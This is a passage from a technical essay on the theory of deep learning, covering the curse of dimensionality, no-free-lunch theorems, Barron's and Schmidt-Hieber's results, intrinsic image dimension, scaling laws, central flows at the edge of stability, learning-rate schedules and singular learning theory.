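examples. With fewer, it gets a fair share of the bumps wrong, and each of those contributes a squared error of order h^(2s) over its cell. Solving for h turns this error into n^(−2s/(2s + d)), the rate in Stone's theorem. *Minimax-optimal nonparametric regression in high dimensions*, a paper of 2014, contains the count in general form: the logarithm of the number of functions that lie at least ε apart is at least of order (1/ε)^(d/s). With ε = h^s, this is the number of cells.

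The argument does not involve training, so it also applies to a network that has reached a global minimum, or to one chosen by an infinitely fast computer. The missing theorems described in premises 1 and 2 could not have improved the rate for this class of functions. *On the rate of convergence* notes that the only way to get a better rate is to assume more about the function's structure. For example, if f is a sum of functions of one variable each, the rate for d = 1 can be reached with any number of variables.

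### The no-free-lunch theorem

Smoothness is itself an assumption. Without any assumption about the right answers, learning is impossible in a much stronger sense. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) shows this with an example about bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds and wants to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possibilities for those two. Any prediction is completely right in one, half right in two and completely wrong in one, so its average score across the four is 50%, whatever the first six tasted like.

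The same counting argument works for any number of yes-or-no inputs, d. Averaged over all possible ways to label the 2^d combinations of inputs, every learning algorithm labels exactly half of the unseen combinations correctly. With 30 inputs there are about a billion combinations, so a learner that has seen half a billion of them still gets half of the rest wrong on average, or a quarter of the total. This is the worst case of the curse for data, because the only remedy is to see nearly all the combinations.

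David Wolpert, who proved early versions of the theorem, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Choosing the model that does best on held-out data would then be no more justified than choosing the one that does worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this reading. The average gives every labelling equal weight, which amounts to assuming that past examples carry no information about new ones, and they find no good reason for this assumption in Wolpert's papers.

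They defend a weaker claim that doesn't rely on averaging. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. So no algorithm is best everywhere, and each has some built-in preference that suits certain problems. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this match between algorithm and problem as an inner product, which multiplies a measure of the algorithm's performance on each possible target function by that function's probability and adds up the results. An algorithm does well if it performs best on the functions that tend to occur.

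Guarantees are still possible, but they are relative to an assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods take as input both the data and a class of models chosen by the user, and that learning theory shows these methods do well compared with the best model in that class. The linear classifier's guarantee was of this kind.

The assumption can be very broad. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a preference for data that a short program can reproduce is enough for all interesting problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive* (2023) adds that real problems share a lot of structure and that the preferences of neural networks fit it well. Both arguments still depend on an assumption, since a preference for short programs fails on labels without a pattern. Such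 a preference can also reduce the data needed but leave a search too long to carry out, as with the 1,000-bit programs.

Premise 3 is therefore true in the sense that nobody can prove that deep networks avoid needing exponentially more data as the dimension grows for every smooth function, since Stone's theorem shows that no method does. But it does not follow from the first two premises. The linear classifier avoided the problem because its guarantee compares it only with other linear classifiers of limited weight, so the guarantee is useful only for data that suit them. A deep network could avoid it too, with or without a proof, if its data have a structure it can use, such as images that vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways or a target function built from simple parts. Finding out whether photographs and texts have such structure requires studying them, because it cannot be proved by a theorem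 about training.

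## Which structure in data lifts the curse

Deep networks with a suitable architecture can match Stone's rate for smooth functions. But *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) notes that the results proving this also show that deep networks remain subject to the curse unless one assumes more about the target. Mathematicians have proposed several such assumptions, each of which reduces the role of the number of inputs d, but the difficulty tends to return in a constant or in a condition that nobody knows how to check for photographs or text.

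### Functions made of slow waves

Most well-behaved functions are sums of waves with different directions and frequencies. Write f̂(ω) for the strength of the wave with frequency vector ω. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, measured how strongly a function f oscillates by

C = ∫ |ω| · |f̂(ω)| dω

which adds up the strengths of all the waves, each multiplied by its frequency. The single wave cos(ω·x) has C = |ω|. Barron proved that, for inputs of length at most r, some network with one hidden layer of n neurons approximates f with

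mean squared error ≤ (2rC)²/n

Doubling the number of neurons halves this bound, whether there are ten inputs or ten million.

The proof uses random sampling. A wave varies in only one direction, so one can build it from steps in that direction, and a neuron with large weights and an S-shaped activation function is nearly a step. The function f is therefore a constant plus a weighted average of steps with heights of at most 2rC. If we draw n of these steps at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and average them, the variance at each input is at most (2rC)²/n. This bound does not depend on how many steps there are to choose from, just as the error of an opinion poll hardly depends on the size of the country. At least one draw must do as well as the average draw, so a network this accurate exists.

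The neurons have to be chosen to suit f. Barron also proved that with n features fixed in advance and only their coefficients adjusted, the squared error for some function with the same C is at least of order n^(−2/d). Halving this bound takes 2^(d/2) times as many features, about a million times as many for d = 40. The bound holds because there are exponentially many mutually orthogonal waves of similar frequency, and n fixed features cannot cover them all.

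This lower bound also applies to lazy networks, whose features stay where they started, as in the theorems about very wide networks. Training on n examples changes the output of such a network by a combination of n fixed functions, one for each training input, whatever its width. The curse therefore remains for lazy networks, even though they are the setting in which convergence to a global minimum is easiest to prove. They need exponentially more examples as d grows, even for functions that a small network with adjustable neurons could represent.

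The weak point of Barron's theorem is the constant C, which he warned can often be exponentially large in d. His examples include functions of binary inputs. For the function that decides which of two 15-bit integers is larger, C is at most about 1,500, so about 91 million neurons are enough for a mean squared error of 0.1. The number of neurons required grows only as the fourth power of the number of bits. If the 2^30 answers are random, the same calculation gives a C of about 1.2 million and requires 6 × 10^13 neurons, far more than the number of possible inputs. A small network can suffice even without a small C. A single neuron can compute a majority vote over any number of bits, yet the sum of wave strengths that Barron uses to bound C for functions of binary inputs grows faster than any power of the number of bits.

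Smoothness alone guarantees a finite C only if f has about d/2 derivatives, or 1,538 for a CIFAR-10 image. Nobody can measure C for the function that assigns labels to photographs. *On the ability of neural nets to express distributions* (2017) describes computing or approximating C in general as an open problem.

Barron's *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* extends the theorem from the number of neurons to the amount of data. With N examples and a suitable number of neurons, the mean squared error is at most of order C·√(d·ln N/N). Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes four times as much data for any d. Stone's rate gives the same factor of four for functions with d/2 derivatives, so Barron's condition is about as favourable as very high smoothness.

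Barron's theorem removes the curse for parameters and data, but not for computation, because the estimate assumes that someone has found weights that fit the data well. Barron showed that it is enough to add and adjust one neuron at a time, which simplifies the search, but he knew of no algorithm that provably succeeds in time polynomial in d.

### Images with few degrees of freedom

The manifold assumption is that real inputs lie on or near a curved surface inside the space of all possible inputs, and that the surface's number of dimensions, d′, is small. Random pixels, for example, almost never form a recognisable picture. If a camera moves around an object while the light changes, the images may have thousands of pixels but depend on only a few quantities, such as angle, distance and brightness.

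In the cell-averaging method that reaches Stone's rate for s = 1, only cells that contain data matter. A surface of dimension d′ passes through about h^(−d′) of the h^(−d) cells of side h, so d′ replaces d in the rate. Berner and colleagues describe a network construction that uses the same structure. It covers the surface with patches, flattens each patch with a linear map, approximates the function on the flattened patch, and joins the pieces. For functions with k derivatives, the network needs about ε^(−(d′+1)/k) weights for an error of ε. The number of pixels no longer appears in the exponent, but the number of weights still grows exponentially with d′.

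Pope, Zhu and colleagues estimated d′ for common image collections in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021). Their method uses the fact that the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows as r^d′, so the 20th-nearest neighbour is about 20^(1/d′) times as far away as the nearest. This ratio is 4.5 on a flat sheet and 1.16 in 20 dimensions. The estimates depend on how many neighbours the calculation includes, which ranges from 3 to 20. The last column below gives the result of applying Stone's formula for functions of limited slope (s = 1) to these estimates.

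| Images | Numbers per image | Estimated dimension | Extra data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 to 13 | 23 to 181 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 | 181 to 16,000 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 | 16,000 to 5.9 million times |

At 40 dimensions, which is within the range for ImageNet, halving the squared error takes 2^21, or about two million, times as much data. That is far less than the factor of 10^463 for all 3,072 variables in CIFAR-10, but nobody has ever improved an image classifier by collecting two million times as many photographs. Low dimension therefore cannot be the whole explanation unless the function that assigns the labels is also very smooth. If that function had 20 derivatives, 40 dimensions would require only four times as much data.

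The estimates are uncertain. The method assumes that images are independent draws from a smooth surface and that their density is constant within small neighbourhoods. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether these assumptions hold for photographs. They checked the method on artificial pictures of dogs from a generative network, which turns a list of random numbers into an image. When they let only ten of those numbers vary, the estimate was about ten.

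Pope and colleagues used the same generator to test whether dimension affects learning. They trained a standard network to tell two breeds of dog apart in images of a fixed size, generated from 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers. With more free numbers, the network needed more training images to reach a given test error. They then kept 128 free numbers and varied the image size from 16 × 16 to 256 × 256 pixels, which made little or no difference. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they resized the images by copying or dropping pixels, and copied pixels add no information. On real photographs, data sets with a higher estimated dimension were generally harder to learn, but the learning curves sometimes crossed. They concluded that dimension matters, but that other properties of the data do too.

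### Functions built from small parts

A function of many variables may be composed of simple operations that each take only a few inputs. For example, one can sum 1,024 numbers by adding them in pairs, then adding the 512 results in pairs, and so on for ten rounds, so that each operation has only two inputs. Berner and colleagues describe the idea that networks exploit such compositional structure as an important line of reasoning. Poggio and colleagues reviewed this line of reasoning in 2017.

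Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, turned it into a theorem about data. He assumed that the target has the form

f = g_q ∘ … ∘ g₁ ∘ g₀

where the functions are applied from right to left and each component of each gᵢ depends on at most t variables. The exponent in the best possible rate then depends on t and on the smoothness of the components, but not on d. Suppose that 1,024 inputs are combined in pairs as above, but by arbitrary functions of limited slope instead of addition. With t = 2, the squared error falls as n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, and halving it takes about four times as much data. For a general function of 1,024 variables with limited slope, it would take 2^513 times as much.

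Deep ReLU networks reach this rate even when how the target breaks down into parts is unknown. Schmidt-Hieber also proved that wavelets, a good classical method that combines fixed wave-like functions, converge more slowly on such targets, by a factor that grows as a power of n.

The constant in the theorem's bound can be large, because an error in an early component passes through all the later ones. If each of ten levels can double an error, the final error can be about a thousand times as large. The theorem also requires the components to be reasonably smooth. Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that every continuous function is a composition of additions and functions of one variable, but those functions can be so jagged that the decomposition does not help with learning.

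The third drawback is that the result depends on training. Schmidt-Hieber's networks are sparse, meaning most of their weights are zero, and they reach the best rate if and only if their empirical risk is close to the lowest that any such network can achieve. Finding such a network involves choosing which weights to set to zero, a problem that ordinary gradient descent does not solve. Schmidt-Hieber left open how far practical training methods fall short of the lowest risk. A proof of convergence to a global minimum in this setting would supply a condition that the theorem currently assumes.

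### A grammar with synonyms

The random hierarchy model is an artificial task for testing whether ordinary training finds compositional structure. Its rules resemble a grammar and are chosen at random at the start. Each class can be written as any of m strings of s high-level symbols, each of those symbols as any of m strings of s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. The m strings for the same class or symbol are synonyms, since exchanging one for another never changes the class. The network receives only the s^L symbols at the lowest level and has to predict the class.

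With s = 2, L = 10 and m = 8, an input has 2^10 = 1,024 symbols. Producing an input takes 1,023 choices, each among eight synonyms, so each class has 8^1023, or about 10^924, possible inputs. A method that had to train on a fixed fraction of them could never learn the task.

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, the networks trained by stochastic gradient descent fell into two groups. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) reports that networks with a single hidden layer did need a substantial fraction of all possible inputs when the grammar had as many synonyms as its vocabulary allowed. Deep convolutional networks needed far fewer, about

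number of classes × m^L

In the example, m^L is 8^10, or about 10^9 for each class. Since 8 = 2³, this equals d³, where d = 2^10 = 1,024 is the length of the input. The data requirement grows as a power of the length instead of exponentially.

The proposed explanation is that synonyms have the same statistical relationship with the class. If two strings of bottom-level symbols occur equally often with every class, a network can treat them as the same and work with shorter inputs at the next level. The relationship between one short string and the class is weak, and each further level of synonyms weakens it. It becomes distinguishable from sampling noise at about m^L examples per class. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a thesis that covers the same work, attributes the success of deep networks to representations that stay the same when one synonym replaces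 another.

Depth alone does not lift the curse, since deep networks in the lazy regime still suffered from it even when their layers matched the levels of the grammar. This result from training runs agrees with Barron's worst-case lower bound for fixed features.

The formula comes from experiments and an approximate calculation, so it does not guarantee that training will succeed. With eight synonyms, it requires a billion examples per class, far more than any image collection has. Reducing the number of synonyms to two lowers the requirement to 1,024, close to the 1,281 or so per class in ImageNet. No one knows the equivalent of m for photographs, or whether a fixed grammar with equally common synonyms describes them.

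### A small network that samples cannot reveal

Several of these theorems show that a small network can approximate the target function, but not whether anyone can find that network from examples. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) asked what happens when we know only that good small networks exist for the target. They considered all functions on the d-dimensional unit cube that ReLU networks with n nonzero weights can approximate to within n^(−α) everywhere. For α = 10, using ten times as many weights divides this error bound by ten billion.

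A learning algorithm sees only the function's values at m points, which Grohs and Voigtlaender take to be free of noise. They place no limit on its running time. For networks with at least three layers, the best guarantees are as follows:

- If the error must be small at every input, it cannot fall faster than m^(−1/d), however large α is. For an error of 0.1 with 40 inputs, this means about 10^40 samples, ignoring constants. If the number of layers is unlimited, no power of m can be guaranteed at all.
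- If only the root-mean-square error must be small, some algorithm achieves m^(−1/(2 + 2/α)), which is close to m^(−1/2) when α is large. For an error of 0.1, this means a few hundred samples, again ignoring constants. No algorithm can do better than m^(−3/2).

Most of the difference arises because a small network with large weights can output a spike around one point and zero everywhere else. A spike of width h fits into about h^(−d) different places in the cube. With fewer samples than places, some places contain no samples, and an algorithm cannot tell whether one of them contains a spike. Missing the spike causes a large error at its top but hardly changes the average error, because the spike occupies so little of the cube.

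Classical polynomial approximation has no such gap for smooth functions, because algorithms that work from samples can reach the full accuracy that polynomials allow. Networks can represent many more functions, including ones with spikes that samples miss, so we learn much less about a target from knowing that some small network fits it. Penalising large weights does not remove the gap. The favourable result for average error also does not show that gradient descent will succeed, because the algorithm it relies on may take impractically long.

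This does not contradict the theorems of Barron and Schmidt-Hieber. They assume more than a small network's existence, and their errors are averages.

Berner and colleagues discuss targets that solve known equations, such as those describing how heat spreads or how the price of a financial option changes. The solution at any point is an average over random paths, and averaging n sampled paths gives an error of order 1/√n in any number of dimensions, as in Barron's proof. If small networks can represent the starting values and the rules for the paths, a moderately sized network can represent the solution. The equation supplies the structure, so nobody has to guess it from data. In experiments on heat equations, the computation needed to train such networks grew only polynomially with the dimension. But Berner and colleagues describe the convergence of stochastic gradient descent on these problems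 as completely open, and very high accuracy remains hard to reach in practice.

### Measured scaling laws

Developers of language models have measured how performance changes with the amount of data. For a model with N parameters that sees each of D training tokens once, Finzi and colleagues give the standard formula for the loss on new text:

R = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that remains however large the model and the data become, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to many training runs. (This α is unrelated to the one in the theory-to-practice gap.) Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 and found β to be about 0.37. Halving the last term, the part of the loss due to limited data, therefore takes about 6.5 times as much text (2^(1/0.37)).

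Whether a power law is evidence against the curse depends on the size of its exponent, β. Stone's rate is also a power law in the number of examples for any fixed d, but its exponent becomes very small as d grows, which is the curse. For functions of limited slope, the exponent is 0.37 when there are between three and four variables. With 1,000 variables it would be 0.002, and halving the error would take 2^501 times as much data. A language model may take thousands of tokens as input, but its average loss falls as if the problem had very few variables. The comparison is loose, since Stone's theorem concerns squared error and not the loss of a language model.

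This seems to have more to do with the data than with the networks. Finzi and colleagues note that the power law relating loss to computing power varies considerably between kinds of data, but only weakly with the architecture and training method. We would expect this if the structure of text or images determined how fast a reasonable learner can improve.

The formula shows how fast the learnable part of the loss shrinks within the measured range, however, and cannot establish that the rest is unlearnable. If part of the loss fell as slowly as D^(−0.002), a hundredfold increase in data would reduce that part by only 1%, and nearly all of it would be included in the fitted value of the irreducible loss, E.

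Like an average error rate, an average loss can hide rare failures. A loss of 10 nats on one token in a million adds only 0.00001 nats to the average. Under the rates of Grohs and Voigtlaender, a sample can likewise be large enough for a low average error but far too small for accuracy at every input, which matters for robustness.

Several researchers have tried to derive the exponents from properties of the data. Bahri and colleagues argued in 2021 that the exponent should shrink as the intrinsic dimension of the data grows, and the results of Pope and colleagues point in the same direction. Another possible approach uses the random hierarchy model, in which the number of levels and synonyms determines how much data a task needs. Neither approach provides a proof that derives 0.37 from actual text. Finzi and colleagues say the reasons for the power law are not yet well understood. Simon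 and colleagues list predicting scaling laws among ten open research directions, and say that no one has yet found a simple way to characterise data distributions.

### Does premise 3 hold?

Premise 3, that no proof rules out a need for exponentially more data, is true of smooth functions in general, as Stone's theorem showed. It is false for the functions Barron and Schmidt-Hieber studied, because their theorems rule out that need. Photographs and texts show signs of helpful structure, but nobody has proved that they satisfy the assumptions of any of the theorems.

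The bumps in the proof of Stone's theorem show that proofs of convergence and generalisation would not lift the curse by themselves. On a target made of these bumps, a generalisation bound could be small only if the network also failed on the training data. Lifting the curse requires an assumption about the data, and theorems about training become useful once that assumption is in place, as with Schmidt-Hieber's sparse networks.

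The training record of an existing network shows how much data was enough. The residual network that Göring and colleagues certified misclassified 4.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images after training on at most 50,000 images. Whatever structure in the data made this possible, that many examples were enough for that average error on that distribution. The scaling laws provide similar evidence for text. In practice, networks therefore appear to escape the curse on average, although no proof explains why.

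The missing explanation matters more for a system that nobody has built yet. An engineer cannot use a theorem to calculate how much data a new task will need, because the relevant constants, such as Barron's C or the number of synonyms, are unknown for real data. Engineers usually train several small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to larger models. The forecast is reliable only if the larger models follow the same curve.

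## Theories that predict training without proving guarantees

An engineer who fits a curve to small models and extends it to a large one relies on a tested law, not a theorem. A theorem holds in every case that meets its assumptions, while a tested law is a formula that has matched measurements so far. The law may be much more precise than any theorem about the same quantity, but it can have exceptions, and the evidence for it covers only the conditions tested. For example, the descent lemma is a theorem, but ordinary training violates its condition, so the tested law that sharpness tends to settle at about 2/η is a better guide to what happens.

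### A smooth path through the oscillations

At the edge of stability, the weights swing back and forth across a valley in the loss. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) looked for the smooth path through the middle of the swings, which they call the central flow, instead of trying to predict each swing.

A loss with two weights, ½yx² − 0.01(x + y), is enough to show the idea. It simplifies an example in Berthier's *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026). The floor of the valley lies near x = 0, the curvature across it is y, and the second term pushes y upwards, which makes the valley steeper. With η = 0.3, the critical sharpness is 2/0.3, or 6.67. Each step changes y by 0.3 × (0.01 − ½x²), so y climbs by about 0.003 per step while x is small. Once y passes 6.67, the swings in x grow.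 When ½x² exceeds 0.01, y falls again and the swings die down. The individual swings are complicated, but the average of x² is easy to calculate. It must be 0.02 for y to stay around 6.67 over the long run, which means swings of about 0.14.

The general derivation works the same way. Write the weights as w̄ + xu, where w̄ is the middle of the swings, u is the most sharply curved direction and x is the current displacement. With S for the sharpness and ∇S for its gradient, the gradient of the loss L is approximately

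∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + x·S·u + ½x²·∇S

Over many steps x averages to zero, so the middle term vanishes. The last term remains because x² is never negative. If σ² is the average of x², the middle of the swings moves as

dw̄/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²·∇S)

Oscillating gradient descent therefore reduces the sharpness as well as the loss, although nobody asked it to. To find σ², Cohen and colleagues require the sharpness to stay at exactly 2/η whenever it would otherwise rise further, which gives

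σ² = 2·(∇S·(−∇L)) / |∇S|²

In the two-weight example this is 0.02. When several directions reach the critical sharpness together, a table of variances and covariances replaces σ². The penalty disappears when no direction has reached the critical sharpness, and the weights then follow the slope of the loss.

Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent and its central flow side by side from the same starting weights. They used six architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and recurrent networks, on a subset of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting task. The two sets of weights generally stayed close, much closer than gradient descent stayed to the path that ignores oscillations. The flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations. Under this theory, the measured loss is the loss along the central flow, which only falls, plus a contribution from the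 oscillations, so it can rise for a while during successful training.

They derived a similar flow for RMSProp, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and is essentially Adam without momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next). When they removed the sharpness penalty from this flow, it moved into more sharply curved regions, where it had to take smaller steps, and the loss fell more slowly. So RMSProp seems to be fast partly because it steers away from sharp regions, and not only because it adapts its steps to them.

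The derivation is informal, and Cohen and colleagues say that it rests on experiments rather than proof. It covers only training on the whole data set at once, without momentum. Simulating the central flow takes so much computation that they could test it only on small networks. The flow is less accurate at large learning rates and for ReLU networks, whose kinks the expansion above cannot handle. At very large learning rates, the real optimiser sometimes diverged midway through training, but the central flow never did.

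### Derivations and rivals from 2026

Berthier looked for a setting in which the central flow is the exact limit of gradient descent. He splits the loss into g + εh, where g forms a steep valley and the small term εh pushes the weights along its floor. As ε shrinks, three timescales separate. The weights jump across the valley at every step, the sharpness rises and falls over about 1/√ε steps, and the weights drift along the valley over about 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.01, these timescales are about 1, 10 and 100 steps. The slow drift is the central flow, and the other two movements appear as corrections of order √ε.

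Berthier describes his results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence, because his method matches terms of equal size without bounding the remainder. He also has to assume that the sharpness never exceeds 2/η in the limit, and he notes that artificial examples break this assumption. Dropping the −0.01x term from the two-weight loss shows how this can happen. Nothing then keeps x away from zero, so x shrinks to almost nothing while y climbs towards 6.67, and it takes a long time to grow back. If y starts at 1, the sharpness in exact arithmetic reaches about 15, more than twice the critical value, before x regains its original size.

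In *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026), the limit on the sharpness is a result and not an assumption. The model has one equation for the middle of the swings, one for their direction and one for their size x:

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)·x

The swings grow when the sharpness is above 2/η and shrink when it is below. Large swings push the weights towards flatter regions, so the sharpness settles by itself. The model also reproduces the overshoot when training first reaches the edge of stability, which the central flow smooths away. A basic simulation takes about three times as much computation as gradient descent, whereas each step of the central flow requires computing the leading curvature directions of the loss and solving a separate optimisation problem. Marion does not claim that the derivation always applies. It fails on a perfect parabola, for example, because the curvature is the same everywhere and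 nothing can stop the swings from growing.

A third model, rod flow, treats two successive weight settings as the ends of a rod and follows its middle and length. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive both it and the central flow from a single function of two weight settings w and w′:

L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/(2η)

This function is stationary exactly where gradient descent either stands still or jumps back and forth between w and w′. Rod flow averages over the jumps alone, while the central flow also averages over the slower rise and fall of the sharpness. They used the same construction to derive central flows for momentum methods, including Adam and AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, and these flows tracked the real weights in their experiments. This removes one of the limits of the 2024 work. Random batches are harder to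 model, since Cohen and colleagues were unsure whether training with them follows any fixed smooth path.

### A convex bound that fits language models

Central flows began as an explanation of measurements. A second successful prediction came from a theorem that its users applied where its assumptions fail. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, studied how the learning rate should change during training. They write the rate at step t as γ·ηₜ, where ηₜ is the schedule, or shape, and γ sets its overall height. For a convex loss and stochastic gradient descent, the expected excess loss after T steps is at most

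A·D²/γ + γ·B·G²

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, G limits the typical length of the gradients, and A and B depend only on the schedule. A is 1/(2(η₁ + … + η_T)), so larger steps reduce the first term. They also increase the second, which measures the disturbance from noisy or overlong steps. The best height is γ = (D/G)·√(A/B), and the bound is then 2DG·√(AB).

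For a constant learning rate, the bound is DG/√T times the square root of about 1.6 + ln T. The linear classifier's bound had the same form without the logarithm, but it applied to the average of all the weights visited, while this one applies to the final weights, which engineers keep. For 50,000 steps, the factor multiplying DG/√T is about 3.5 with a constant rate and 2.0 if the rate falls steadily to zero from the start. Lowering the rate steadily to zero over only the last fifth of training gives most of that improvement, with a factor of 2.2.

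Language models show the same pattern, in which both the loss and the bound drop suddenly when the learning rate begins its final descent. Schaipp and colleagues compared the bound with loss curves for a 210-million-parameter model under two common schedules and several training lengths, and found that the shapes were very similar. Only the shapes can be compared, because D and G are unknown for a language model and Schaipp and colleagues set both to 1.

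They then used the bound to choose learning rates. The best peak rate falls as 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps, so a rate tuned for a short run is too high for a longer one. They tuned the rate for a run of 50,000 steps, then extended the run to 100,000 and 200,000 steps. According to the bound, the rate after the reused part of the short run should drop to 52.5% of its old value for the first extension and 37.5% for the second. In models of 124 and 210 million parameters, this lowered the loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the old rate. The gain is small, but matching it at the old rate would have taken about 6% more training for the first extension and 7.25% more for the second.

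The bound also predicts that a schedule needs about twice the peak learning rate if it falls throughout training rather than only over the last fifth. In a search over learning rates for the smaller model, the best values matched this ratio almost exactly. The final loss was 2.9535 with the first schedule and 2.9660 in the best run with the second.

The theorem doesn't guarantee any of this, because a language model's loss is not convex and the models were trained with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately, whereas the theorem covers plain stochastic gradient descent. Schaipp and colleagues proved a similar result for a wider family of methods and repeated some tests with stochastic gradient descent on ImageNet. The bound still cannot account for any difference between optimisers, and they have no explanation for why convex theory fits. When a worst-case bound is used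 outside its assumptions, it should be trusted only as far as experiments support it.

### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see such results as the beginning of a science they call learning mechanics. Like mechanics in physics, it would describe how a system moves, in this case how weights move under the forces that data and training exert on them. It would predict a few aggregate quantities accurately in typical cases instead of bounding the worst case. They offer five lines of evidence:

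- Some simplified networks have exact solutions. Without its nonlinear functions, and under suitable starting conditions, a deep network learns the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and weaker ones later. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones.
- Very large networks can be simpler to describe than small ones, as in the lazy and mean-field regimes.
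- Simple laws describe some aggregate measurements. Besides scaling laws and the edge of stability, there is neural collapse: late in training, the last hidden layer's features for each class gather tightly around one point, and these points are equally far apart.
- Theory can separate the settings that engineers choose before training. Under a rule called μP for scaling weights and learning rates, the best learning rate stays almost constant as a network widens, so engineers can find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one.
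- Different systems behave alike. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The evidence is uneven. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind μP concerns infinite width and does not fully explain why the rule works at practical sizes. How similar two networks look also depends on the measure of similarity. The paper's case is also made by people who build such theories, including Jeremy Cohen and Arthur Jacot, whose work on central flows and infinite width supplies part of the evidence.

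Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. They reply to the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory by noting that the successful networks are recent, that many more people now study them, and that other sciences took decades too. Some sceptics think language models are too complicated to explain from first principles. Simon and colleagues agree that explaining them will take a long time, but point out that theories of single components already help with tasks such as choosing learning rates. Other critics say that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its capabilities and goals to psychology, and they expect to need all three. They also argue that even if AI systems work out the theory first, people will still need one they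 can understand in order to oversee those systems.

A theory of training may be correct and still be little help in predicting what a model will do when someone asks it for something dangerous.

### Hoogland and singular learning theory

Hoogland (2023) criticises the older theory much more harshly. In *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, he calls the pursuit of bounds misguided and says they serve "mainly as political benchmarks". He wants more work on explaining observations such as double descent. His preferred foundation is singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings give the same function.

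Suppose a model has two weights and outputs a·b·x, and the right output is always zero. Its loss is proportional to (ab)², which is zero along both axes. If a and b lie between −1 and 1, then (ab)² is below 0.0001 on 5.6% of the square, whereas an ordinary bowl, a² + b², is below 0.0001 on 0.008% of it. Singular learning theory describes how this low-loss region shrinks as the permitted loss ε goes to zero. Its area shrinks roughly as ε^λ, ignoring a logarithm, with λ = 1 for the bowl and λ = ½ for the product. A bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2. When the model can represent the truth and the number of training examples n is large, the expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n, so a network with a small λ generalises as if it had few weights. This result applies to Bayesian prediction, which averages over all weights in proportion to how well they explain the data. It does not determine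 which single setting of the weights gradient descent will return.

Readers of the post wanted theories to make predictions, and Ege Erdil commented that theories of deep learning had mostly explained facts that were already known, which is easy to do informally. A commenter called interstice said a theory should predict non-trivial properties of real networks, and thought that singular learning theory did this less well than the infinite-width kernel theory that Hoogland dismisses. Hoogland agreed that he had not yet given enough evidence and said the post was the first of six. Daniel Paleka advised him to submit the argument to a venue where specialists could check the mathematics. Hoogland said he planned a more technical version, and acknowledged that theorists were also doing interesting, less classical work.

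By 2026 the programme was recognised but had not become the common foundation Hoogland expected. Simon and colleagues describe it, along with developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's internal structure forms in stages during training, as seeking the same fundamental theory with different tools. They discuss it as a neighbouring approach, not as one of their five lines of evidence. Hoogland had also expected research on networks' internal mechanisms to adopt the programme's language. According to Simon and colleagues, that research is still largely qualitative and has no agreed definition of a mechanism.

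The learning-rate result counts against his wider claim because a bound of the kind he considers uninformative led to the kind of prediction his critics asked for.

### What theorems still add

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, agrees that theorems about idealised models seldom yield testable predictions about real ones. He proposes starting from an idea about how networks work, deriving an observable effect, and designing an experiment to look for it. The infinite-width theory fits this pattern. It implies that early in training a wide network should behave like its linear approximation, and that the agreement should improve with width and fade as features change. Later experiments on image networks found this behaviour.

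He still credits theory with precise definitions, constraints and organising principles, and constraints are hard to get without it. Training runs could not have established Stone's limit on learning smooth functions, because the limit covers methods that nobody has invented yet. Theorems also help to show where a law stops holding. Experiments had already shown that central flows fail at large learning rates, but Berthier's analysis identifies a condition that the prediction depends on, which is that sharpness stays within its limit. If someone turned his derivation into a proof, engineers could check that condition instead of hoping that their network resembled the ones in the tests.

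### What a law of typical behaviour offers safety

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to provide rigorous foundations for AI safety. Their fairly modest reasons are that regulators can hardly govern a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory of training could support the study of networks' internal mechanisms. Existing laws of training already have some value for safety because they help engineers forecast a large model's loss before paying to train it and choose learning rates that keep training stable. When a run departs from its predicted curve, engineers also get an early warning of a possible fault in its data or code.

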